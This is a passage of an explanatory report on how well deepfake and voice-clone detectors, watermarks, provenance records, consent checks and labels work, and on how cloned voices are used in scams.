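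Some detectors look for traces that generators leave, and others compare a clip with one person's real recordings. Software can also check for a mark that the clip's maker added on purpose.

### Looking for traces of generation

Most detectors are *classifiers*, which learn from labelled examples. Developers collect thousands of real and generated clips and run them through a neural network, usually one that has already learned the general structure of speech or images from a much larger collection. The network converts each clip into a list of numbers and then into a single score. During training, software adjusts the network to reduce the error between its scores and the correct labels. The developers then choose a threshold, and the detector flags any clip that scores above it.

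Nobody specifies which traces the network should use, and different generators leave different ones. Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, describe the likely traces of several recent speech models. Maya1 builds speech from a fixed set of audio codes, and rounding the sound to the nearest code leaves small errors. MeloTTS produces the sound wave directly and tends to leave faint repeating patterns at high frequencies. The researchers, who work for the detection company UncovAI, found that a detector effective against one model could fail against another.

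The network may also learn something irrelevant. If all the real examples came from audiobooks and all the fakes from a website, it could learn to recognise audiobooks. It would do very well on a test made from the same two sources and badly almost everywhere else.

### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

Suppose a detector gives five real clips scores of 5, 10, 20, 45 and 60 out of 100, and five clones scores of 40, 55, 80, 90 and 95. With a threshold of 50, it flags the real clip that scored 60, which is a *false alarm*, and passes the clone that scored 40, which is a *miss*. Lowering the threshold to 35 would catch every clone but flag two real clips. Raising it to 70 would end the false alarms but miss two clones.

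The *equal error rate* is the rate of each error at the threshold where the two rates are equal. Here it is 20%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The *area under the curve*, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real clip. It doesn't depend on a threshold. The example has 25 possible pairs, and the fake scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 88%. Guessing gives 50%, and a detector below 50% tends to score real clips higher than fakes.

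Both measures can make a detector look more dependable than it is. Researchers calculate the equal error rate after they know the right answers, but a bank must set its threshold beforehand. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, tested one detector that had an equal error rate of 7.25% on a collection of public figures' voices from the internet, but its yes-or-no answers were right for only 56% of the clips. *VendorBench-100* (2026) describes the same problem in some image detectors, which ranked pictures well but were much less reliable at their default thresholds.

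### How well detectors recognise cloned voices

Detectors have improved quickly on the standard tests. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a challenge with speech from a large number of volunteers in varied recording conditions, including fakes designed to fool detectors. The best entry had an equal error rate of 2.59%. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues reported 0.14% on the same test for a detector that their company sells (*Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, November 2026). *Teffic-Audio* (2026) describes another detector, trained only on openly available data, with an equal error rate of 1.454% across 14 public test sets.

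Those test sets are familiar to everyone in the field, so a test with secret answers is more informative. The company Podonos runs one with 4,524 English clips, half of them real and half from about 25 current speech generators. They last just under five seconds on average. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, reproduce the results for 28 detectors in October 2026, including these:

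| Detector | Real clips flagged | Generated clips missed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% |
| NII AntiDeepfake, free to download | 0.4% | 58.6% |

ARCAS made three mistakes. At the other extreme, one free detector labelled every clip fake, so it caught all the fakes but was right only half the time. Reality Defender gave no result for 17% of the clips, including all those shorter than 1.5 seconds.

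A buyer who looked only at the top of the table would be too optimistic. The real clips are mostly of people reading aloud and come from three public collections, which detectors may have encountered in training. A call centre's customers interrupt, mumble and call from cars, which could cause more false alarms. Podonos has made versions of the clips that imitate telephone lines, but had published no results for them by November. Podonos also warns in its *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* that it will have to keep updating the test as new generators appear.

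*RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by adding compression, echo, music and other sounds to clips in several languages. The fakes came from ten speech generators, including ElevenLabs, Cartesia and Qwen3-TTS. The winning team's equal error rate was 5.10%, compared with 42.6% for an older detector that the organisers supplied as a baseline. One team's rate rose from 1.27% on the English practice clips to 5.67% on the final test.

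Detectors do even worse on clips that people have actually posted. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested freely available detectors on fakes that circulated in 2024. Their AUC was on average 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than on the academic test sets their developers had used. Li and colleagues later collected 24,529 speech segments of 180 public figures from seven social media platforms. The 11 detectors they tested had equal error rates between 40% and 50% (guessing gives 50%). One of them had an equal error rate of 0.15% on an older laboratory test and 49.40% on this one.

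ARCAS did much better on the same segments, with a rate of 11.05%. At its normal threshold, it caught 79% of the fakes and flagged 4% of the real speech. These results are probably the best available guide to how a leading detector performs on voice clones of well-known people, but the collection is biased. Li and colleagues included a fake only if the video was labelled as AI-generated or the speaker said something clearly out of character. They left out doubtful cases, so the believable fakes that would do the most harm may be missing.

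### How well detectors recognise generated video

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video detectors on five-second silent clips, each showing one person speaking. Of these, 271 were real and 2,420 came from seven recent generators, including Kling 3.0 and Google's Veo 3.1. The best detector had an AUC of 69.7%, compared with 89.9% on an earlier collection of face-swaps and animated faces. Several others were close to 50%, which is what guessing would give. On clips from Grok Imagine, one detector had an AUC of 13.6%, meaning that when a real clip was compared with a fake one, it usually rated the real clip as more likely to be fake.

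Old training data explains much of this. The developers had trained all nine detectors on a 2019 collection of altered faces, in which most of the picture was genuine footage. A modern generator creates the whole scene, so there may be no join around the face to find. When the researchers retrained the best detector on clips from one new generator, its AUC rose to at least 93% on three commercial generators it hadn't seen in training. But it didn't improve on Kling, and training on a different generator lowered the average.

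The researchers made many of the DF26 clips from written descriptions, such as "a man with short, dark, spiky hair". These clips don't show the person in the original video, so they aren't replicas in the sense that matters to someone who wants to complain. The clips made from a real opening frame are closer to replicas, because they show the person in that frame doing something new.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead tested detectors on real political fakes, using 173 videos and 232 images that had mostly circulated on social media. No academic or government detector had an AUC above 73.67% on the videos. Paid detectors generally did better than free ones, but they also struggled, especially with video. Rankings on older tests don't help much in choosing a detector. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) ranked six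 detectors on generated videos of crises and compared that order with their order on an earlier public test. The correlation was only 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

### Why accuracy falls

New generators are hard to detect because they don't leave the traces a detector has learned. Li and colleagues showed how much training data matters by training the same detector design on eight collections. On their social media clips, the best of the eight detectors had an equal error rate of 27.65%, meaning it misclassified more than a quarter of both the real and the fake clips, and the worst had a rate of 49.40%.

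Compression can remove the evidence that a voice is synthetic. To make a file smaller, software discards detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, including high frequencies where some generators leave traces. Echo and background noise can cover up irregularities in timing. But compression alone no longer defeats the best detectors. On the ASVspoof 5 benchmark, the detector ARCAS was right at least 99.69% of the time in each of 12 conditions, which included mobile phone compression and Bluetooth.

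Playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it again harms detection more. In one test, ARCAS detected 99.84% of the original fakes but only 57.62% after they were re-recorded. The room and the second microphone add their own sound to the whole recording. The same thing happens when someone films a television or plays a voicemail to a friend.

A detector that gives one verdict for a whole file is also bad at noticing small edits. Selvarajan and colleagues tested ARCAS on recordings in which an AI voice had replaced part of what the speaker said:

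| Share of the clip that was fake | Fakes caught |
|---|---|
| All of it | 99.97% |
| Half or more, but not all | 95.08% |
| 25–50% | 65.17% |
| 10–25% | 26.73% |
| Less than 10% | 4.00% |

A three-second altered phrase in a one-minute recording would fall in the last row. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because most of the missed clips scored very close to "real". Software that examines each second separately is more suitable for a disputed confession or business call. But if somebody cuts the word "not" from a genuine sentence, the recording contains no generated speech for it to detect.

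False alarms can also affect some groups more than others. In a test with eight languages, ARCAS flagged 22.3% of real Polish speech as fake, but no more than 4.4% in any other language. A bank that uses an automated check could therefore wrongly flag Polish speakers far more often than German speakers, and it wouldn't learn this from a leaderboard based on English speech.

Some people will try to fool a detector. A fixed collection of clips can include some such attempts, as ASVspoof 5 did, but it can't adapt to a particular detector as a determined person might. A good score on such a collection is therefore weaker evidence of how well a detector handles deliberate attacks than of how well it handles ordinary clips.

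### Most alarms can be false when replicas are rare

A detector might catch 95% of replicas and wrongly flag 2% of real clips. If a platform ran it on 100,000 clips, 100 of which were replicas, it would catch 95 of the replicas but also flag 1,998 of the 99,900 real clips. Only 95 of its 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5%, would be correct.

In general, if *r* is the share of clips that are replicas, *c* the share of replicas caught and *f* the share of real clips flagged, then

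share of alarms that are right = *rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

Even a tiny false alarm rate matters when nearly everything is real. The table applies ARCAS's results to the same 100,000 clips:

| Detector's error rates | Replicas caught | Real clips flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| ARCAS on the Podonos clips | 100 | about 100 | about half |
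| ARCAS on the social media clips | 79 | about 4,260 | 1.8% |

If a bank hung up on every caller that the detector in the first row flagged, it would turn away 21 genuine customers for each clone it stopped. It would do better to check flagged callers another way, such as by calling the customer back.

A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms from 4.5% to about 69% if its errors were independent of the first detector's. Independence is unlikely if the developers trained both detectors on similar clips, because both may misclassify the same noisy recording.

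The same detector is much more useful where replicas are common. Perhaps one in ten clips that people report to a platform is a replica, in which case about 84% of the detector's alarms would be right. Such a check would help the teacher whose pupil posts a clone of her voice, though a clean result would not prove that she had said the words.

### Would people and software do better together?

Software can now tell cloned speech from real speech better than most people can. In Müller and Choong's listening game, their detector was right 94.5% of the time and the players 68.7%. The detector did worst on speech from models that work like chatbots, predicting one audio code after another, and from models that refine random noise into speech, but it still caught about 84% of the clones from each.

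People and software detectors are closer in accuracy on the newest video. In 232 sessions, Shykula and colleagues showed people the same kinds of clips they used to test the detectors. Participants recognised 76.0% of the real clips and 52.6% of the generated ones, an average of 64.3%. The best detector had an equal error rate of 35.9%, so it would be right 64.1% of the time at the threshold where it misclassifies real and generated clips at the same rate. Most participants were students at technical universities, and a less technical audience might do worse.

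People and software also make different mistakes. Participants called 25.2% of the clips from one generator fake, almost exactly the rate at which they called real clips fake, so they apparently couldn't tell these clips from real ones. Yet the best detector for those clips had an AUC of 83.8%. Participants caught 76.5% of the fakes from Grok Imagine, while most of the detectors ranked them as more real than the genuine footage.

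These differences suggest that people and software together could do better than either alone, but much depends on how an organisation combines them. Müller and Choong propose sending clips to a person when the software's confidence is low, but they haven't tested this. It wouldn't catch many of the fakes that ARCAS missed on social media, because the software typically rated them as real with high confidence.

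Having a person listen to every flagged clip isn't a good solution either. Suppose a reviewer is as accurate as the average listener in Barrington's naturalness test, who correctly identified 60.8% of clones and 67.4% of real clips. If her mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, she would confirm about 58 of the 95 correct alarms in the earlier example and 651 of the 1,998 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct would rise only from 4.5% to about 8%, and she would wrongly clear 37 clones that the detector had caught.

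Müller and Choong cite a 2022 experiment by Groh and colleagues in which 15,016 participants judged videos about as accurately as the software did. Participants who saw the software's prediction were more accurate than either people or software alone, but a wrong prediction often misled them. A reviewer can add more by making checks the software can't, such as finding the full interview a clip came from or asking the speaker's office about it.

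### Comparing a clip with one person's real recordings

A detector that knows how a particular person speaks doesn't have to recognise every new generator. Gerstner (2026), in *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, describes a simple version. Gerstner, a researcher at the US National Security Agency, first took about two minutes of each person's genuine speech. An existing speaker-recognition network turned the recordings into speaker embeddings, the lists of numbers that cloning systems also use, and Gerstner averaged them into a profile. The network then did the same with the questioned clip, and a formula compared the two:

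similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* is the profile and *b* the embedding of the clip. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If it is below a threshold, the software treats the clip as fake.

A network that had not been trained on fakes averaged an AUC of 98% across 46 speakers, and 91% on clips of celebrities and politicians from the internet. But cloning systems are designed to match the same kind of embedding that the detector uses, and ZONOS3-Mini's clones scored closer to the reference clip than genuine second recordings did. If a detector's profile of a person came mainly from that reference clip, it might be more likely to reject the real person than the clone.

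The profile can also be misleading because, as *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (2026) points out, an embedding may reflect the microphone or the room instead of the speaker. A politician who usually speaks in a studio could then fail the test when calling from a train. More detailed profiles may help. *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection* (Salvi, Negroni and colleagues, 2025) divides speech into individual sounds and compares each with the same sound in the person's real recordings. This is about as accurate as comparing whole clips, but it lets an investigator see which sounds don't match. *Profiling the Voice* (2026) takes a similar approach and also builds the profile from real speech alone.

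Software can also check whether a face moves the way a particular person's does. *ExposeAnyone* (2026) describes a model that learns how one person's facial expressions go with their speech. If the model predicts the expressions in a questioned video badly, the face may not be moving as that person's does. Its average AUC was 94.44% on OpenAI Sora 2 videos of three well-known people, where earlier detectors had failed. Three people are too few to show how well it would work for everyone.

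These methods suit presidents and film stars, who have hours of verified recordings. To use them, the grandmother's phone company would need a profile of her grandson, and in Illinois it would probably need his written permission to create one. The company would also get some false alarms when he had a cold.

### Watermarks and provenance records

A *watermark* is a hidden signal that a generator adds to whatever it produces. In one simple method for audio, the company keeps a secret pattern *w* of small positive and negative numbers. It adds a faint copy of the pattern to each clip *x*, multiplied by a number α that is small enough to keep it inaudible. To check a clip, the company's software multiplies the sound by the secret pattern, point by point, and adds up the results:

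Σ(*x* + α*w*)*w* = Σ*xw* + αΣ*w*².

Speech is unrelated to the pattern, so the positive and negative values in the first sum mostly cancel out. The second sum grows with every point, so the total becomes large if the watermark is there, and a longer clip provides more evidence. Newer systems train one neural network to add the mark and another to find it. Compression and noise are applied between the two so that the networks learn marks that survive ordinary processing.

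Finding a watermark is good evidence that a particular company's tool produced or altered at least part of the clip. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the clip is genuine, because it may come from another company's generator, heavy processing may have destroyed the watermark, or somebody may have run a downloaded model and switched off the step that adds the watermark. The EU's marking rule will put watermarks or similar signals in more commercial output, but it won't stop anonymous users from removing them.

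A *provenance record* is signed data attached to a file that states how someone made and edited it. The best-known standard is C2PA, and its records are called Content Credentials. A camera or editing program calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. It puts the hash in a statement about the file's origin and signs the statement with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, and recalculate the hash to see whether the file has changed. When someone edits the file with compatible software, the program adds a new signed entry that refers to the old one.

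A valid signature, unlike a detector's score, doesn't become less certain when a better generator appears. But it shows only who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The signer could have lied, or pointed a camera at a screen. The signed record is also easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't copy it and many websites remove it when people upload a file. A watermark can carry a reference number that leads to a stored copy of the record.

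These records most help people who want others to trust their recordings. A newsroom could sign its interviews, and a politician could sign every official statement, so that the public could confirm which ones are genuine. An unsigned clip might still be real, particularly if a bystander filmed it on an old phone. Conversely, Lin and colleagues warn that when platforms label some AI content, users may conclude that everything without a label is trustworthy.

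Provenance records and watermarks don't help the grandmother much. A phone call has no attached file to hold a provenance record, and her phone would have to be programmed to look for the right watermarks.

### Why software can't recognise permission

Suppose our 20-year-old actor licenses a clone of her voice to a company for radio plays, and somebody steals a copy of the model. An employee of the company and the thief could type the same sentence with the same settings and produce identical files. A perfect detector would correctly report that both were AI-generated, but it couldn't tell which one was authorised because they sound the same.

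Gerstner has tried to solve part of this problem for voice conversion. Converted speech keeps the real speaker's manner of talking, so software could check whether an actor is "driving" her own clone. The original speaker-recognition network relied mostly on how the voice sounded, so Gerstner retrained it to group clips by the person driving them. The results were promising in a small test on six people. But the method requires earlier samples of the authorised person's converted speech, and it doesn't work when somebody types the words instead of speaking them. It could also reject a lawful use, such as a colleague performing through the actor's clone with her consent.

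To recognise permission, software would need a record of what the actor agreed to, including the permitted uses, the end date and any withdrawal. A provenance record could refer to that agreement. The replica's creation date in the provenance record would also be useful, because under the NO FAKES bill a company could keep using replicas it made before a licence expired but couldn't make new ones. If the company writes and signs the record itself, it could overstate what the actor allowed, so the actor would need a way to see and correct the record.

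Software could then check simple terms, such as whether the licence had expired, but it couldn't decide whether Potter's agreement to a recording for accessibility and e-learning covers train announcements.

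## Do cloning tools and platforms check consent, and do labels help?

Software can't determine from a finished clip whether the person consented, so a cloning service has to check for consent before it makes the clone. Commercial services do this in several ways, and some barely check.

### How a service can check

The simplest check is a box that customers tick to declare that they have the right to clone a voice. It doesn't stop anyone who is willing to lie, but it might prompt an honest manager to ask an employee before cloning their voice, and it gives the cloning company grounds to close the account of someone who lied.

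A spoken consent statement is much stronger. The service displays a text, ideally one that names the company and the intended use, and the person whose voice it will clone reads it aloud. Software transcribes the statement to check the words, then compares the voice with the uploaded recordings, which makes it hard for a customer to consent on a stranger's behalf. If the service changes part of the text each time, an old recording of the person won't match it. The statement could itself be AI-generated, so the service also needs a detector, and detectors make errors.

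Someone who has lost her voice to illness can't pass this check, though she has a better reason than most to want a clone and may want one made from old home videos. A service could have its staff handle such requests individually. The software also can't detect whether an employee read the statement freely or because her manager was standing next to her.

Other services ask the customer to record the voice live instead of uploading a file, which makes casual misuse less convenient. But unless the speaker also reads a consent statement, the recording doesn't show that she knew what it was for.

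Identity documents show who the customer is, which helps the police if the customer commits fraud. They don't show that the speaker agreed, and a passport has no voice sample to compare with the recording. Customers also have to trust another company with copies of their documents.

A blocked list does not rely on users' honesty, because the service stores voice profiles of famous people and refuses to clone a recording that matches one. It protects only the people on it. Michigan Public (2024) carried a report on a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to clone the voices of eight politicians with six tools. ElevenLabs blocked the American and British politicians but cloned the continental Europeans, including Emmanuel Macron. A list of politicians and film stars also does not protect the teacher, the grandson or a little-known voice actor like Potter.

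A registry of licensed voices instead lets customers choose from people who have already agreed. Speechify, a text-to-speech company, offers licensed voices of Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow. A registry can set a price, an end date and a list of forbidden uses for each voice. But it offers little protection if the same service also lets customers upload a recording of anyone, as Speechify does.

### What Consumer Reports found

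Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, tried to clone an employee's voice with six services, using publicly available audio. It succeeded easily with four, according to its March 2025 report. Brookman (2025) described the test to a Senate subcommittee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*.

| Service | Check on the speaker | Name or email enough for an account? |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box or similar declaration | No |
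| Lovo | Ticked box or similar declaration | Yes |
| PlayHT | Ticked box or similar declaration | Yes |
| Speechify | Ticked box or similar declaration | Yes |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | No |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Yes |

Some news stories reported that five services had weak safeguards instead of four. The fifth was Resemble AI, whose live recording check the researchers easily got past, according to NBC Miami. Only Descript had a check that was at least somewhat effective. But Descript asked for only a name or email address to open an account, so it could be fairly confident that the speaker had agreed while knowing very little about its customer. A service needs to check both the speaker's consent and the customer's identity.

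The six companies aren't a random sample of the industry, because Consumer Reports chose cheap or free products with a range of safeguards. It also cloned only one employee's voice. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that some companies didn't answer its questions. Even this small test is enough to show that a stranger could make these clones without the speaker's help.

Consumer Reports wants companies to confirm consent with a unique script, take credit card details so that investigators can trace fraud, and block phrases that scammers often use. The last proposal would be the hardest to get right. A filter that stops scammers from using a grandson's cloned voice to ask for bail money might also stop a novelist from producing an audiobook in which a grandson makes the same request. However, the novelist can complain to the company and wait a day for an answer, a minor inconvenience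 that is worth accepting to make the scam harder.

Consumer Reports later delivered a petition with more than 75,000 signatures to the Federal Trade Commission, according to its *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*. Consumer Reports doesn't appear to have repeated the test. The closest thing to a retest covers only Speechify, one of the six companies. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, asked the commission and state attorneys general to act against Speechify. Law students at UCLA prepared the complaint and tried the product.

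By then Speechify was also asking people to read a script, but Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that the software never checks whether the recording matches the script. The students cloned the voices of a private individual and a public figure. They also cloned President Biden's voice from a speech and had it deliver the message from the New Hampshire robocall. Speechify's voices read out several typical scam scripts too, including one in which a grandchild begs for $5,000 in bail.

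These allegations come from a group that wants regulators to punish the company, but a regulator could easily verify them. If they are accurate, the script may be worse than no script, because it reassures people whose voices it doesn't protect.

### Sora's consent feature

OpenAI tried a more ambitious system for faces and voices in Sora, a video app it launched on 30 September 2025. Users could record themselves to create a "cameo", a replica that they or their friends could put into generated videos. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), the app notified people when somebody used their cameo and let them approve the use or delete the video. OpenAI promised in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that only the person shown could decide who used the replica, and that they could withdraw access at any time. They could also see unpublished drafts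 that other users had made with it.

This was better than most contracts for replicas. Potter can't see what customers generate with Iona, whereas a Sora user could inspect every video and delete the ones she disliked. But deleting a video from the app didn't remove copies that people had already downloaded and posted elsewhere.

The cameo feature protected people who had joined. OpenAI also said it would block depictions of public figures who hadn't, but the block failed almost immediately. During the invitation-only launch, users generated videos with the face and voice of *Breaking Bad* star Bryan Cranston, who had not agreed or been paid. Cranston told SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October he, the union, OpenAI and talent agencies issued a joint statement, reproduced in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). OpenAI expressed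 regret, said it had strengthened its safeguards and committed to responding quickly to complaints.

According to the joint statement, OpenAI had required from the start that people opt in to the use of their voice and likeness. The rule was right, but OpenAI couldn't enforce it on its own model. NPR (2025) reported that OpenAI had announced an "opt-in" policy, which made the rule sound like a concession.

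OpenAI treated copyright differently, initially expecting the owners of films and characters to opt out. The union's leaders told members in a memo that "Opt-out isn't consent", according to TheWrap, though they also gave OpenAI credit for the cameo feature. The copyright and likeness disputes are easy to confuse because a video of Cranston as his *Breaking Bad* character uses both the character, which the studio may own, and Cranston's own face.

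OpenAI then gave users more control over their cameos. Users could keep their replicas out of political videos or ban particular words, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora*. A stricter setting, available by March 2026, limited embarrassing situations and major changes to the person's appearance. These settings let users consent to a kind of use without approving each video. The software still had to classify videos as political or embarrassing, and people disagree about what counts as either.

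In the same month OpenAI also relaxed its rules to let users make videos from photographs of family and friends if they declared that the people in them had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos, especially those showing children, and watermarked any that users shared. But it relied on the user's word for consent, as the four weakest services in the Consumer Reports test had. OpenAI described no way for people in photographs to see unpublished drafts, although people with cameos could.

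OpenAI posted the new rule on 23 March, and a day later Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company was closing Sora to save computing power and concentrate on other products. The app and website shut on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September as the closing date for the API, which lets other companies' software use the model, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Given this timing and the reported reasons, the closure doesn't show that consent controls were unpopular or too expensive.

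Sora may return in another form. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on talks with a film-tools startup. Its founders include the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former head, Bill Peebles, according to a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*. OpenAI and the startup hadn't settled terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would get the model itself. OpenAI has promised to permanently delete users' Sora data after any final period for exporting it. People who recorded cameos have reason to hold OpenAI to that promise, since they agreed to appear in a social app, not a professional film tool.

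### YouTube's search for faces

A consent check by one cloning service doesn't stop someone from making the replica with another tool, so YouTube looks for replicas after people upload them. Its likeness detection compares faces in new videos with the faces of enrolled people, much as its Content ID system searches for copyrighted material.

YouTube offered the tool to some of its paid creators in 2025. In March 2026 it extended access to a trial group of officials, election candidates and journalists, and later to Hollywood celebrities, including those without a YouTube account. In May it began opening the tool to anyone aged 18 or over, although Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* noted that not everyone could use it yet.

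To enrol, a person must submit a government-issued identity document and a short video of their face. The document makes it harder to enrol as someone else and ask YouTube to remove that person's videos. YouTube creates a face template from the video and from images in the person's own uploads. It stores the template, the video and the person's legal name for up to three years after they last sign in, but deletes this data if they leave the scheme. People can separately choose whether YouTube may use their templates to improve its detection models. YouTube says it won't train Google's generative models on the data without consent.

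The system also has to scan the faces of everyone else in each video, including children, to find people who have enrolled. YouTube says that it discards those scans immediately and can't identify people who haven't enrolled. But people who enroll must give YouTube a good copy of their own face, and Malwarebytes reports that privacy advocates worry the tool will get people used to giving large companies their biometric data.

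When the software finds a match, the person reviews the video and can leave it up or ask YouTube to remove it under its privacy rules. YouTube's staff then decide, considering among other things whether the video is parody or satire. The software sometimes flags genuine footage, which YouTube won't remove under those rules, though the person may have a copyright claim if they own the footage. This is a sensible way to handle permission, because an actor who licensed a replica can leave the video up and YouTube doesn't have to guess whether a license exists.

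The tool has two large gaps. As of May, it still searched only for faces, although YouTube had said it was working to add voices in 2026. A teacher whose pupil posts a clone of her voice over a still picture would have to find the clip herself and complain. The tool also searches each video only once, at upload, so it apparently won't find replicas posted before the person enrolled.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses face matching more narrowly. In 2024 it began testing a system that compares faces in suspected scam advertisements with public figures' profile pictures. If the faces match and Meta concludes that the advertisement is a scam, Meta blocks the advertisement without waiting for the celebrity to complain. Blocking without a complaint is reasonable for fake investment offers, which hardly any celebrity would have approved, but it would be a poor way to handle songs or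 comedy.

### Do labels change what people believe?

Platforms and lawmakers often propose labels for replicas that stay online, but a label can only help if viewers see it. At launch, every Sora video carried a visible watermark. By March 2026 OpenAI promised one only on "many" videos, though every video still carried a signed provenance record. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with such a record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real footage, and they had to open the video's description to see this.

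Labels affect belief when people see them. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-generated pictures and videos. Some labels described how the content was made, while others warned that it might mislead. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, but labels that only identified the content as AI-generated did little to change whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with it.

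A deepfake can still harm the person it depicts when a warning makes viewers less likely to believe it. In three experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, psychologists at the University of Bristol, showed participants a deepfake of somebody confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many who were warned that the video was fake still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who said they believed the warning.

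Psychologists had already found that people keep using false information after someone corrects it. One explanation is that a vivid confession is easier to remember than the warning attached to it. Participants may also have suspected that a fake confession was based on something true. The results probably apply more to strangers than to people the viewer knows well, because a stranger's confession may be almost the only evidence the viewer has. A parent who has known the teacher for years has other evidence, but a label under the pupil's clip might do little to restore her reputation with a parent who has never met her.

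### When warnings make people doubt real recordings

A general warning that deepfakes are circulating can be worse than no warning. For example, if a warning lowers the share of viewers who believe a fake clip from 60% to 45%, and the share who believe a genuine one from 80% to 65%, fewer people believe the fake but viewers are no better at telling the two apart. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found a similar effect in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). Their warnings made people more likely to dismiss real political videos as fake, without helping them recognise fakes.

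A label on a specific clip avoids some of this problem if it is accurate. Altay and Gilardi tested both accurate and inaccurate labels in a 2024 study of 4,976 people in the US and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Altay and Gilardi traced it to participants' assumption that AI had written the whole article without human help.

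The effect was found with headlines, and its size may not carry over to voices. But the assumption could well hurt our 20-year-old actor. If she licenses her clone for a radio play and corrects every line herself, listeners who see the accurate label "AI-generated" may wrongly conclude that nobody performed it. "Made with an AI version of her voice, which she approved" would be more informative, although somebody would have to verify her approval.

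Some evidence also supports Lin and colleagues' worry about unlabeled content. Pennycook and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that when only some false headlines carried warnings, people were more inclined to believe the false ones without warnings.

### A label is not permission

Listeners can learn from an accurate label how a recording was made, but the label doesn't replace the consent of the person they hear. Even if she consented, they may not know that she never spoke the words. A service could therefore record her permission when it makes the clone and label anything a customer publishes with it.

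## How are convincing clones used to deceive and degrade people?

Criminals don't label their clones as AI-generated, and they rarely need perfect ones. A scam succeeds if one person believes a cloned voice for a few minutes. Fake sexual images can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows that software made them.

### Why a rough clone is often good enough

A scammer chooses the conditions in which the victim hears the clone. Suppose a grandmother answers the phone and hears what sounds like her grandson, sobbing over a poor line that he has crashed a car. After ten seconds, a human accomplice posing as his lawyer takes over the call. The clone has spoken only a sentence or two and hasn't answered any questions. A voicemail is easier still to fake, because nobody can interrupt it.

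A scam caller's story matters at least as much as the voice. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (2026), Heiding, Verdun and colleagues gave each of 4,100 American adults one scam to judge, as a recording or a transcript. When the caller was an AI, 16.5% on average said they would comply or weren't sure. The figure was 36.1% for a cloned voice playing a sister in distress. The voice wasn't that of the participants' own sister, so the scam can't have worked by sounding like someone they loved. How persuasive the caller seemed was the best predictor of compliance, whether participants thought they were hearing a person or a machine.

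These were survey answers, and "not sure" counted as compliance. In a real emergency, people might be more careful because their money was at stake, or much less careful because they were frightened.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes a test of cloned voices on people who knew the speaker. Researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one person's voice in each pair and used it to call the other from what looked like a trusted number. The calls were highly persuasive, but seven pairs are too few to give a success rate, and the trusted number may have persuaded people as much as the voice did. Bhatti and colleagues cite research in which people went along with scam calls despite expressing doubts.

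AI may increase the number of scam calls more than it improves them. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a scammer who paid callers American wages would lose $27 an hour, while the more profitable AI systems would earn $1 to $3. Building such a system would take an engineer about 260 hours, at a cost of roughly $16,000. Even at $3 an hour, the software would have to make calls around the clock for more than seven months to recover that cost. American wages are also the wrong comparison for many gangs. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the groups behind cryptocurrency investment scams mostly operate from Southeast Asia and use trafficked people as forced labour.

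### What the official figures count

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, illustrates that total with cloned calls from relatives in distress and deepfakes in investment schemes. Investment scams make up by far the larger part:

| Type of fraud | Losses in AI-related complaints | All reported losses | AI share |
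|---|---|---|---|
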